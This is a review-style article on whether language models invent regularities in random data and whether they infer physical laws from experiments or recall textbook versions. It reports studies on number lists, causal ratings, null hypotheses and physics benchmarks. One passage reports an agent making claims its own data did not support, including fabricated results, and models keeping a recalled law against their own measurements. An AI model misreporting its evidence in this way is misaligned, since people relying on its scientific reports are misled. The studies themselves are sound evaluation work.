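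Then William Herschel discovered Uranus, within 2 per cent of the next place in the series, and astronomers found Ceres in the gap. Many of them then accepted the rule. But the places in the series are fairly close together. If planets lay at random on a scale where each doubling of distance counts equally, about one in seventeen would fall within 2 per cent of some place. One such match is therefore modest evidence for the rule, and two are stronger evidence but not proof. Neptune turned out to be far closer to the Sun than the 38.8 the rule predicted. Kepler's third law did hold for Neptune. From the planet's distance it gives a period of 164.9 years, and the measured period is 164.8.

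Planetary spacing may still follow a weaker regularity, even though the rule failed. Simulations suggest that stable planetary systems tend to have roughly regular spacing, but no accepted theory explains the rule's formula.

In 1913 Mary Adela Blagg, a British astronomer, published a more elaborate version of Bode's law that covered the Sun's planets and the moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. All four systems shared a ratio of 1.7275 and a wavy correction she had drawn from the data. Each system also had four constants of its own, whereas Kepler's law needs only one. With four constants for the four moons of Uranus then known, the formula matched their distances to within about 0.3 per cent. When astronomers later found a fifth moon, Miranda, the formula's prediction for its distance was 6 per cent too low.

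## Do models report regularities where there are none?

They often do, though the wording of the question makes a large difference. In one experiment, researchers asked five models to explain the regularity in lists of random numbers, and nearly three quarters of the answers were rules that did not match the numbers. When the researchers told the models they could call a list random, that share fell to 22 per cent.

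Other studies have looked for the same tendency in patient records, research proposals and reports about companies. Most of their results suggest it too, but they are harder to interpret because some of the tests would also make a careful reader look biased.

### What "no regularity" can mean

As Blagg's formula showed, a formula with enough constants can match any short list of numbers. Take 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, a list produced at random. If n is the position in the list, then

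2 + 31(n−1) − 55(n−1)(n−2)/2 + 95(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/6 − 125(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)/24

gives all five numbers exactly. But the formula needs five fitted numbers to reproduce five, so it is no shorter than the list. It also predicts that the sixth number is −68, although the source only produces numbers from 1 to 99.

Some formula fits any finite set of data, so a more useful meaning of "no regularity" is that no rule is both shorter than the data and able to predict more of them. *The program is still there* (2026), a study of automatic search for programs that generate sequences, requires a rule to pass both tests. A rule is unlikely to pass the second by luck. If the held-out numbers are random and each can take 99 values, a rule has one chance in 99 of predicting one and about one in a million of predicting three.

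Evaluators can also make sure a relation is absent by building the data themselves, either by drawing numbers at random or by shuffling one column of a real table. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) points out that any association found after such a shuffle is false by construction. But shuffling removes only some regularities. A list that is mostly zeros is still mostly zeros in a new order, and *The program is still there* reports detecting leftover structure in shuffled sequences. Null data lack one particular relation, so a model that describes a different one may be right.

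### Random lists of numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Idola Tribus of AI* after the philosopher Francis Bacon's phrase for the human habit of supposing more order in the world than there is. They made 724 lists of whole numbers and showed models the first five numbers of each. In 262 lists the numbers followed an exact rule, such as adding 8 each time. Another 262 followed the same kinds of rule except for one number that was off by 1. The last 200 were random, except that in half of them each number had to be larger than the one before.

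The prompt began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence", which implies that there is one. OpenAI's o3 then graded all the answers, including its own, with information on how each list was made. An answer was valid if it did not contradict the five numbers, even if it was not the intended rule. Calling a list random was also valid, unless the list had an exact rule.

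The models did well when there was a rule to find. On average, 100 per cent of answers were valid for lists with a constant difference, 98.8 per cent for lists with a constant ratio, and 85.4 per cent for lists whose differences grew steadily. GPT-4.1 accounted for most of the shortfall on the lists with steadily growing differences. For the 100 unrestricted random lists, an average of 26.8 per cent of answers were valid.

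Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an extra sentence telling the model it could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the results for the 100 unrestricted random lists. The omitted answers are rules that did fit the five numbers.

| Model | Said "random" | Wrong rule | Said "random" when allowed | Wrong rule when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
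| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 92 | 83 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 48 | 87 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 57 | 93 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 69 | 30 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 14 |

With the first prompt, the five models gave 436 rules for these lists, and 366 of them (84 per cent) contradicted the numbers. These errors are easier to detect than the invented laws described so far, since anyone can check the rule against the list. For example, o3 answered that each number in 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 comes from reversing the digits of the previous one and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. That works for the first step (45 + 29 = 74) but fails at the second (47 − 29 = 18, not 24). Other answers from o3 and o4-mini referred to atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

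A rule that fit the list counted as a success, even though it could still be an invented law. In a pilot test, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained the random list 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 by saying that the numbers after 85 cycle through the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers, which are indeed 1, 3 and 34. In the main test, o3 described 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two interleaved series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. The second series has only two numbers, so there is always a step size that fits. The first has three, and about one random list in 200 would have evenly spaced numbers in those three places. A model that can try hundreds of such patterns will sometimes find one that fits. The 26.8 per cent therefore overstates how often the models avoided inventing a law. They called the list random in only 12.8 per cent of answers.

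In the random lists that had to rise, each number was larger than the last by between 1 and 10. A model could have given this loose regularity as its answer, but on average only 35.4 per cent of answers were valid. In most cases the models gave a more precise rule that was false.

When o3 graded its own 100 answers on the random lists, it accepted 52 and rejected 48. Of the accepted answers, 28 were "random", so it rejected 48 of the 72 rules it had stated, or two thirds. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognised them as incorrect. But the information that the list was random was available to o3 only when it graded the answers, not when it wrote them. Its grades therefore show that it could detect most of these errors when asked to check, but not that it recognised them while writing.

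### The effect of allowing "random"

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the average share of "random" answers on these lists from 12.8 to 75.8 per cent and cut the number of wrong rules from 366 to 110. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, producing 70 of those 110 wrong rules. It labelled more lists random than before, but every rule it still gave was wrong.

Allowing the models to call a list random did not lead them to call regular lists random too. On the lists with an exact rule, average scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

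The lists with one wrong number are harder to judge. When permitted to call a list random, o4-mini did so for 59 of the 100 lists in one of these categories, and the grader accepted this. But a list such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 would follow a simple rule if the 8 were a 7, and a scientist who measured it would want to hear about that rule. For the list 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 said that each number is 8 more than the last. The grader marked this wrong because the last step is 7. If the numbers were readings from an instrument with an error of 1, o3's answer would be the best available. So the scores on these lists don't separate a model's ability to notice an exception from its tendency to report a rule that nearly holds.

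Ishikawa and colleagues checked the grader, o3, against their own judgments on only 21 answers about four lists. They disagreed with it once on whether an answer was acceptable, when it rejected the Fibonacci rule and they accepted it. An error rate of that size could shift the percentages by several points but could not explain the difference between the two prompts.

### Treatments that make no difference

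A pattern can also be missing from a comparison. Suppose 200 people have an illness and half of them take a pill:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

Forty people took the pill and got better, which can sound like success to someone who does not look at the second row. Psychologists measure the relation with

ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause),

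the chance of the outcome when the possible cause is present, minus the chance when it is absent. Here ΔP = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. If 60 of the people who took the pill had recovered, it would be 0.2. A negative value would mean that recovery was less common among those who took it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. In every list ΔP was zero, meaning that patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. Some treatments and illnesses had invented names, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", and others were real, such as paracetamol for fever. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving only the number.

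The median rating was about 75 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro (an appendix gives 50). GPT-4o mini never answered 0, Claude answered 0 4.6 per cent of the time, and Gemini 20.5 per cent. The models rated the invented treatments at least as highly as real drugs, so prior knowledge of real drugs does not explain the high ratings.

The rating scale makes these numbers hard to interpret. The correct answer was the lowest rating, so every error counted as belief in the treatment. A model that ignored the records and picked numbers at random would average 50. Carro and colleagues themselves warn that models may avoid extreme values, which would produce positive ratings even without a causal illusion. The scale also had no option for insufficient evidence, and the prompt labelled 50 as "quite effective", so a model that chose the midpoint because it was unsure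 would appear to endorse the treatment.

That last answer would sometimes have been reasonable. In one list that Carro and colleagues print, 26 patients took the medicine and 6 did not, and half of each group recovered. ΔP is zero, but with only 6 untreated patients, the true difference could easily be 30 or 40 percentage points in either direction. The first 13 patients in the list also all took the medicine and recovered. Carro and colleagues suggest that an early run like this might raise the ratings, but they did not vary the order.

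The most useful missing comparison is with lists in which the treatment works. If a model gave 75 to a useless treatment and 95 to a good one, it would be reading the records but using the scale badly. If it gave 75 to both, it would be ignoring the untreated patients, perhaps by reporting only the share of treated patients who recovered.

The same models seemed less prone to see causes where there were none when they could answer in words. In an earlier paper, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave them 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between a first name and a share price, and asked for news headlines. Claude's headlines claimed or suggested causation 17.5 per cent of the time, Gemini's 28.9 per cent and GPT-4o mini's 35.4 per cent. An earlier study of press releases written by people found similar exaggeration in 22 per cent. These results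 suggest that a median of 75 overstates how often a model would tell a reader that a useless treatment works, but the tasks differ in more than their answer format, so the comparison doesn't prove that the scale caused the high ratings.

### Choosing between two equally good groups

Comparing models with people helps show whether an odd answer comes from the model or from the question. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and about 100 people per task the same material, adapted from psychology experiments.

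In the first task, participants read 39 reports about animals in two groups and chose which group a new teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69 per cent of the reports were good in both. In the second task, they chose between the shares of two companies, one with 16 good and 8 bad reports and the other with 8 good and 4 bad. In the third, they read two stories about suspicious coincidences and rated how connected the events were, from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

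| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller group of animals | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer reports | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rating of the coincidences | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the unbiased result in the first two tasks, and anything well below it as a false association between the larger group and good behaviour. That reading is doubtful because participants had to choose, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't pick an option. The instructions for the animal task said there was no right or wrong answer. A participant who considers the two options equal and always breaks the tie the same way will score 0 or 100 per cent without believing that one is better.

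A reader also has a good reason to break the tie in favour of the larger group. If the reader starts with no idea how well a group behaves, so that any share of good behaviour from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the best estimate after seeing the reports is (good reports + 1)/(all reports + 2). This gives 19/28, or 67.9 per cent, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, for the smaller. The larger group's estimate is slightly higher and more certain, so a careful reader could pick that group every time.

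Mai and colleagues ran more informative, controlled variants on four of the models. When both groups had the same number of reports and the same share of good ones, the models' choices were mostly close to even, so they were not just reacting to names or particular statements. In another variant, the larger group had a slightly worse record, with 16 good reports and 8 bad, against 9 good and 4 bad for the smaller group. The models still chose the smaller group of animals only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. But the smaller group was now ahead by only about one point on the estimate above, and a cautious reader might still prefer the group with more evidence.

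The last variant, in which both groups of animals had 13 reports but one had 9 good reports and the other had 7, is harder to explain away. By the same formula the estimates are 66.7 and 53.3 per cent, a much larger gap than in the original task, so a sensible reader should have chosen the favoured group more often, but the models chose it less often. GPT-5.2 picked the worse group 29 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the smaller group in the original task. For GPT-4o the figures were 30 and 5 per cent, and the other two models differed in the same direction but by less. Doubling the number of reports therefore influenced these choices more than a real difference in quality did.

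Some of the models' explanations suggest the same mistake. A typical reason for choosing a group was that it "seems to have more positive and helpful examples". The larger group does have more good examples, but it also has twice as many bad ones. Counting only the good ones is an error in weighing evidence, though it is not the same as perceiving a law. The error also depends on the setting, since GPT-5.2 showed no significant preference between the two companies.

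The third task did offer a neutral answer. In one story, a worker is waiting for a meeting about a promotion. The day before it, emails between the boss and a coworker suddenly increase, and the worker is then turned down. In the other, the families of three rival construction company owners stay at the same guest house, and all three companies later raise their prices. People's ratings averaged 4.34. A rating somewhat above 4 seems defensible, particularly for the second story, because rivals who want to fix prices have to meet.

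Mai and colleagues also wrote versions of the stories with clearer evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating for the original coincidences was 6.24. It fell to 2.55 when the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits. It rose to 6.98 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision and that the owners had agreed on prices. The model therefore responded to evidence, but it rated the coincidences less than a point below documented proof. With eight more stories added, its average over all ten was 6.17. These ratings are better evidence of an unsupported inference than the forced choices, though they concern the motives of people in a story and not a relation between measured quantities.

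Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effects but didn't remove them. When Mai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, the gap between models and people shrank from 31 to 20 percentage points for the animals and from 9 to 6 for the companies. For the coincidences, the models' average rating fell from about 24 per cent above people's to 11 per cent above.

### Proposing that there is no effect

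Models may also favour regularities when they suggest what to look for, before they have seen any data. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They gave 26 models the background and open question from each preprint, but not its answer, and asked each model to propose as many hypotheses as the preprint contained.

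Bao and colleagues counted *substantive null hypotheses*, in which the researcher expects to find no effect. These differ from the formal "no difference" statement that accompanies most statistical tests. One example concerns whether changing the mix of political views in people's social media feeds for six months alters their feelings about the opposing party. The human researchers predicted no change, reasoning that such feelings are rooted in stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing views would make people warmer towards the other side, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

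Human authors proposed at least one such null in 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the authors proposed one in 103, Llama 3.1 8B in 33 and o3 in 2. An agent that could search the web proposed a null once. In 90.6 per cent of cases where the authors proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. The gap remained for journal articles published in 2026 without a preprint, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training.

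This failing differs from seeing a pattern in random numbers, because the models had no observations to misread and nobody knew which hypotheses were true. The comparison also favours the authors, who may already have had preliminary results. The prompt asked for "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses and told the models to be creative. A model that has learned how hard it is to publish a null result might leave out null hypotheses for that reason alone. Bao and colleagues do not report testing this with a prompt that invited null hypotheses, as the second prompt for the number lists invited the answer "random".

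They also tested models as judges. Scientists used scales from 1 to 9 to rate hypotheses that models had written about the scientists' own papers, and judge models rated the same hypotheses. The scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the judge models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely widened their range. The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the human authors' 6.20.

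The clustering is also relevant to the patient records, because models avoided the ends of the scale in a task where the right answer was not always at one end. Asking a second model whether a proposed law is good may therefore provide little protection, at least when the second model gives a general rating. o3 did reject most of the bad rules on the number lists, where it could check each rule against five numbers and had information about how those numbers were made.

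### Possible explanations

The explanation with the best experimental support is that models trained to follow instructions try to supply whatever regularity they are asked to explain. When Ishikawa and colleagues changed only the instruction, four of their five models went from rarely answering "random" to doing so more than 80 per cent of the time. These models could evidently detect that they had no good rule, or at least recognise that "random" was the better answer once it was an option.

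Pressure to answer does not fully explain why models report regularities where there are none. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved when it was allowed to say "random". In the stories about coincidences, GPT-5.2 could choose "uncertain" but still gave much higher ratings. Carro and colleagues' scale included 0, but their models had to reply with only a number and could not say that the records were inconclusive.

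Bao and colleagues suggest that models have learned from a literature that mostly reports positive findings. They found that 74 per cent of medical abstracts and 77 per cent of social science abstracts from 2010 to 2025 never state that an effect or difference is absent. A model trained on such text would learn that hypotheses usually predict an effect. This fits the scarcity of null hypotheses, but nobody has tested it by training models on different mixtures of results. It also does not explain well why the models' rules for the number lists contradicted the lists themselves.

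Training on approval may also contribute. After learning from text, most chatbots are trained further with rewards for answers people like, and people may prefer a confident explanation to "there is nothing here". If so, versions from before this stage should propose more nulls. Bao and colleagues compared three small models with their earlier versions. The final versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71 and 91 per cent fewer nulls, but the final version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3 per cent more. The stage therefore matters for some models, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of approval, because the same training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including an instruction to be publishable and novel.

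Reasoning before answering has mixed effects across the studies. On the random lists, the three models that reason at length gave valid answers 31 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-4.1 and none for Llama 3.3. o3 did best on those lists, but in another study it was among the models that proposed the fewest null hypotheses. Reasoning lets a model check a rule against numbers, but it may not lead the model to consider that an expected effect could be absent.

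A brief search found no study that repeats any of these four on models released in late 2026. The newest model they tested for these tendencies is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and all three models in the study of patient records were already in use in 2024. Newer models may do better, but the results so far show no steady improvement. Among OpenAI's models, the share choosing the company with fewer reports rose from 6 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 43 per cent for GPT-5.2, much closer to an even split. But over the same period, the average rating of the coincidences rose from 4.44 to 6.24, further from "uncertain".

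## Do models read the law from the data or recall it?

When observations follow a law, a model can give the correct law either by inferring it from the data or by recalling it from training. The answer looks the same either way, so researchers have built problems on which inference and recall give different answers.

In these tests, models sometimes read the law from the data and sometimes recalled it. When the true law differed from the textbook one, the best models of 2025 usually found it if the data were clean and the measurement was direct. Weaker models often missed it, and one gave the textbook law even though its own measurements contradicted it. In another test, hiding the names and context of a problem roughly halved the success rate.

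### Textbook equations

The standard test for symbolic regression is AI Feynman, a set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark turned into tables of numbers in 2020. A program such as PySR isn't trained on text, so any equation it finds comes from the numbers. The same equations are almost certainly in a language model's training text, so the model could recall them instead of inferring them from the numbers.

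A model can guess a law from the column headings alone. If the inputs are m₁, m₂ and r and the output is F, the obvious guess is Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In a table of pendulum data, the columns L, g and T suggest T = 2π√(L/g).

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, looked for signs of recall by having Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, propose one equation after another. On the Feynman problems, the error fell steeply within the first few attempts. On problems designed to prevent recall, it fell gradually, as expected when a model uses the scores of earlier attempts to improve later ones. The steep fall suggests that the model recalled the Feynman equations, although short equations could also be found quickly without recall.

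A high score on this set is therefore hard to interpret. *InsightSR* (2026), a system in which a language model narrows the search, recovered 95 per cent of the Feynman equations exactly, but the score doesn't show how many the model inferred from the data rather than recalled. Researchers can keep real laws and check the answers for recall, as Huang and colleagues do with their research problems, or they can change the problems.

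### Familiar laws in unfamiliar forms

LLM-SRBench contains 239 problems. For 111 of them, Shojaee and colleagues took a Feynman equation and solved it for a different variable. Rearranging the pendulum formula this way would give g = 4π²L/T², with gravity as the quantity to predict. They kept the new equations similar in length to the originals and dropped any that a model could solve without seeing data.

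The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with new ones. In a problem about the speed of a chemical reaction, the textbook part might be −kA², where A is a concentration, and the new part kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suggested the terms and judged whether each equation was new. Two experts checked that the equations were plausible. No textbook should contain the whole equation, so a model has to find at least the new part in the data.

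GPT-4o also graded the answers by comparing the structure of each proposed equation with that of the true one, ignoring the constants. Its grades matched those of human graders on 94.6 per cent of 130 problems. The share of answers with the right structure is the *symbolic accuracy*.

In 2025 the best system on the rearranged equations was LLM-SR running on GPT-4o mini, with a symbolic accuracy of 31.5 per cent. For the equations with new terms, Shojaee and colleagues give a best score of 28.1 per cent, but that is for materials science alone. Averaged over all 128 of these problems, no system scored above about 14 per cent.

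The systems also did worse on the rearranged equations than on Feynman originals of the same length. This suggests that familiarity helped them with the originals, though part of the gap may exist because the rearranged equations that were easiest to guess were dropped.

Newer models can solve about a third of the rearranged set from memory. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models the descriptions of these problems without any numerical data. GPT-4.1 got 35.1 per cent right and o4-mini 34.2 per cent, both more than the best earlier system got with the data.

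One of these problems asks for the mass of an oscillator, given its mean stored energy E, driving frequency ω, natural frequency ω₀ and amplitude x. o4-mini wrote down the energy of a driven oscillator, averaged it over one cycle and solved for the mass:

m = 4E/[x²(ω² + ω₀²)].

The answer is correct and the physics is competent, but no observation played any part in it.

Later systems fit the benchmark's data much better. On the rearranged equations, InsightSR's predictions were within 10 per cent of the true values for 80.2 per cent of problems, compared with 50.5 per cent for the best system in 2025. However, these scores measure how closely the predictions match the data, not whether the equations have the right structure.

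Scores for structure have stayed low. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge, reports single-digit symbolic accuracy for the methods it compared. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), the best system reached 12.7 per cent on the problems with new terms, against 5.2 per cent for PySR. That study left out the rearranged equations because they may retain clues from a model's training. The judges differ, so these results don't show that systems have got worse since 2025. They also don't show what the leading models of late 2026 could do, since the second study used small open models.

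*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) accepts that problems containing new terms prevent a model from copying a whole equation, but argues that a good score on them doesn't show that the model needed scientific knowledge. An ordinary search over the same building blocks might do as well, and in one of the paper's tests, adding a language model's suggestions to a search changed the score only slightly. To measure what the knowledge contributes, an evaluator would have to pose the same problem with and without its scientific meaning.

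### Hiding the names

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison with a different kind of physics problem. It poses 97 problems at four levels of information. At the first level, the model gets a description of the physical situation, an explanation of each variable and the variable's usual symbol. The second level removes the description, the third also removes the explanations, and the fourth also replaces the symbols with var_1, var_2 and so on.

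The hidden equation is the same at every level. The model may run up to 100 experiments, in which it chooses the inputs and sees the output, and it may test one candidate equation along the way. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Everything shown | No situation | No explanations | No names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
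| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

Gemini and o4-mini lost the most points when Chen and colleagues removed the description of the situation, and only 4 or 5 points when they removed the symbols. Claude lost almost nothing until they removed the symbols. Claude's scores are hard to compare with the others because Chen and colleagues allowed it a tenth as much text for reasoning and answering.

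Gemini and o4-mini partly compensated for missing information by running more experiments. In the problems it solved, o4-mini ran 7 experiments on average when everything was shown and 20 when everything was hidden. But in problems with ten or more variables, both models succeeded only when they had the full description.

The fall from 63 to 28 per cent for o4-mini reflects more than recall. With everything shown, a model can in principle derive the equation from the description without running any experiments. It also gets ordinary help, such as knowing that an input is an angle, and a physicist would also do worse if the inputs were labelled only var_1 and var_2.

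The last column is a better test of inference. With the names hidden, Gemini and o4-mini had little to use except their own experiments, and they still found more than a quarter of the equations.

Chen and colleagues found problems that a model solved with less information but failed with more. A misleading memory could explain this, but so could chance. Telling which would require running the same problems repeatedly.

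### Changing the law

Hiding the names removes the cues to a remembered law. In NewtonBench the cues stay and the remembered law is wrong. Zheng and colleagues started from 12 well-known laws, in fields from mechanics to optics, and changed them step by step into 108 new ones. One series begins with gravity:

| Version | Law |
|---|---|
| Textbook | F = Gm₁m₂/r² |
| Easy | F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 |
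| Hard | F = G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |

Here G′ is a new constant, with whatever units make the equation consistent.

Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, an experiment returns the quantity that the law predicts. In the other two, the law governs one part of a larger apparatus. To study the speed of sound, for example, the model chooses the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, and receives only the time an echo takes to return. It has to divide twice the distance by that time to get the speed before it can look for the law.

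The model can run up to 20 experiments in each of ten rounds. Its instructions include a warning that the laws of physics may differ from those in our universe, so it has no good reason to assume the textbook version.

Models can't solve these tasks by recall alone. GPT-4.1 solved none of them when it had the descriptions but no data, even with a hint that the law had changed. Remembering the original law can still help, because the altered versions are fairly close to it, so the model can use it as a starting point.

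GPT-4.1's attempt at the easy version of gravity, this time with experiments, shows how a remembered law can override data. The model set both masses to 2 and doubled the distance several times. When the distance went from 4 to 8, the force fell from 0.00003337 to 0.00001180, a factor of 2.83. If the force is proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance, doubling the distance divides the force by 2ⁿ. An inverse-square law would give a factor of 4, but a factor of 2.83 gives n = log₂ 2.83 ≈ 1.5.

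GPT-4.1 nevertheless submitted F = 0.00006674m₁m₂/r². At a distance of 4, this formula predicts half the force the model had just measured. The constant came from the experiments, since it is a million times larger than the real gravitational constant, but the exponent came from the textbook law of gravity. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same error in Zhang's F = mv world.

The next table gives symbolic accuracy, in per cent, for models without a code tool. The last two rows are from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, which tested newer, lightweight models with a simple agent.

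| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex apparatus, easy | Complex apparatus, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |

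When GPT-5 could measure the law directly, it did almost as well on heavily altered laws as on lightly altered ones. Its score fell far more when it had to measure through a complex apparatus. Recall doesn't explain this well, because the textbook law is equally wrong in both settings. A more likely cause is the difficulty of separating the law from everything else that affects the reading. GPT-4.1 failed at most of the easiest tasks. It is one of three models in the test that don't reason at length before answering, and all three scored below 10 per cent overall.

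A wrong answer on these tasks may not come from recall. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* attributes 25.1 per cent of 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to claims that the agent's own data did not support, including misread and fabricated results. In another 15.7 per cent, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept it. Strong recall of a textbook law could cause this second error, but so could a wrong idea the agent formed from its first few experiments.

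All 108 laws in NewtonBench differ from the textbook versions, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for always proposing something unusual. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* describes a control for this, in which one simulated room follows ordinary physics and 14 others each change one law. If a model reports a change in the ordinary room, it has invented it. NewtonBench also gives the model the relevant variables, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* notes, so success on the benchmark doesn't show that a model could find a hidden quantity.

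### Noise and the code tool

The scores so far are for measurements without noise. When Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the readings GPT-5 mini received, the smallest amount they tried, 0.0001, cut symbolic accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent, and larger amounts, up to 0.1, cut it further. The numerical predictions of the submitted laws got only slightly worse, so the model was finding formulas with the wrong structure that fitted the data about as well.

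The smallest noise level, 0.0001, should hardly have mattered. If it is a fraction of each reading, two readings, one at twice the distance of the other, still determine the exponent in the gravity example to within about 0.0002. The change in instructions may matter more. When there is no noise, the instructions describe the data as perfectly accurate, so any mismatch disproves a formula. When noise is added, they warn of random errors, and the model may mistake a real mismatch for a random error. Giving the model the noise warning with perfect data would test this explanation.

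Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a tool for running Python code, which should have made the arithmetic easier. It helped the weaker models, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent. On the gravity task, GPT-4.1 used code to compare its data with the inverse-square law. The two disagreed, so it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and arrived at 1.5.

Stronger models scored lower with the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent and GPT-5 mini from 53.1 to 48.1. GPT-5 fell from 75.9 to 73.3, which is not much more than the variation between runs.

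Gemini 2.5 Flash made two attempts to find an altered law of heat. The textbook law is Q = mcΔT, where Q is the heat, m the mass, c a property of the material and ΔT the change in temperature. In the altered law, c is raised to the power 2.5. In one attempt, without code, the model found that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7. It used a logarithm to calculate the exponent, 2.5, and confirmed the result in a new experiment.

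The model used code to test mcΔT, then mcΔT², then mc²ΔT, and the output showed that each was wrong. It then submitted mcΔT anyway, calling it "the most straightforward and universally recognized form of this law". It resorted to recalling the familiar law once it had run out of simple formulas to test.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that being able to run code leads strong models to refine a formula too early. GPT-4.1 used code largely for basic calculation, while GPT-5 mini used it more for fitting formulas to data. Fitting improves the formula a model already has, and the model can stop at a result that looks good enough before considering another form.

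To test this, Zheng and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning, treating "what if" and "alternatively" as signs of exploring, and "confirm" and "verify" as signs of refining. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to use code even once, its share of exploring words dropped sharply. In Qwen3-235B, which the tool helped slightly, the share stayed level. The researchers call these results correlational, and word counts only roughly indicate how either model searches.

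### A constant, an exponent or a term

Some changes to a law are easier to detect than others. A new constant does not change the law's structure, and a single experiment reveals it if the rest of the law is right. A new exponent changes how fast one quantity grows with another, and two well-chosen experiments can be enough to detect it. A new term is harder to find because it may matter only in part of the range.

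One altered version of Hooke's law, the law of springs, adds a squared term, changing F = kx, where x is the stretch, to F = 2k₁x² + k₂x. Suppose both constants are 1. Doubling x from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the force by 2.04, close to the factor of 2 expected from F = kx. Doubling x from 10 to 20 multiplies it by 3.90, close to the factor of 4 expected from a square law. A model that experiments in only one of these ranges will report a single power of x and find that it fits well there.

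Models seem to miss new terms most, though the evidence is indirect because none of these studies breaks down its results by kind of change. Accuracy on Hooke's law, where the medium and hard versions add terms, averaged 35 per cent across all models and settings. Accuracy on gravity, where most versions change a power or the way the masses combine, averaged 49 per cent, even though gravity has three inputs and Hooke's law only one. In LLM-SRBench, the best scores were lower for equations with new terms than for rearranged ones. Both comparisons also reflect other differences, such as the apparatus around the law and the chance to recall a rearranged equation.

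Scoring methods also differ in what they count as an error. The judge in NewtonBench ignores the values of constants but treats r² and r^2.02 as different laws. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guides a search with a measure of structural difference that gives x² and x³ a distance of zero, because it treats the exponent as another number to fit. By that measure, GPT-4.1's inverse-square answer would have had exactly the right structure.

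### When prior knowledge belongs in the answer

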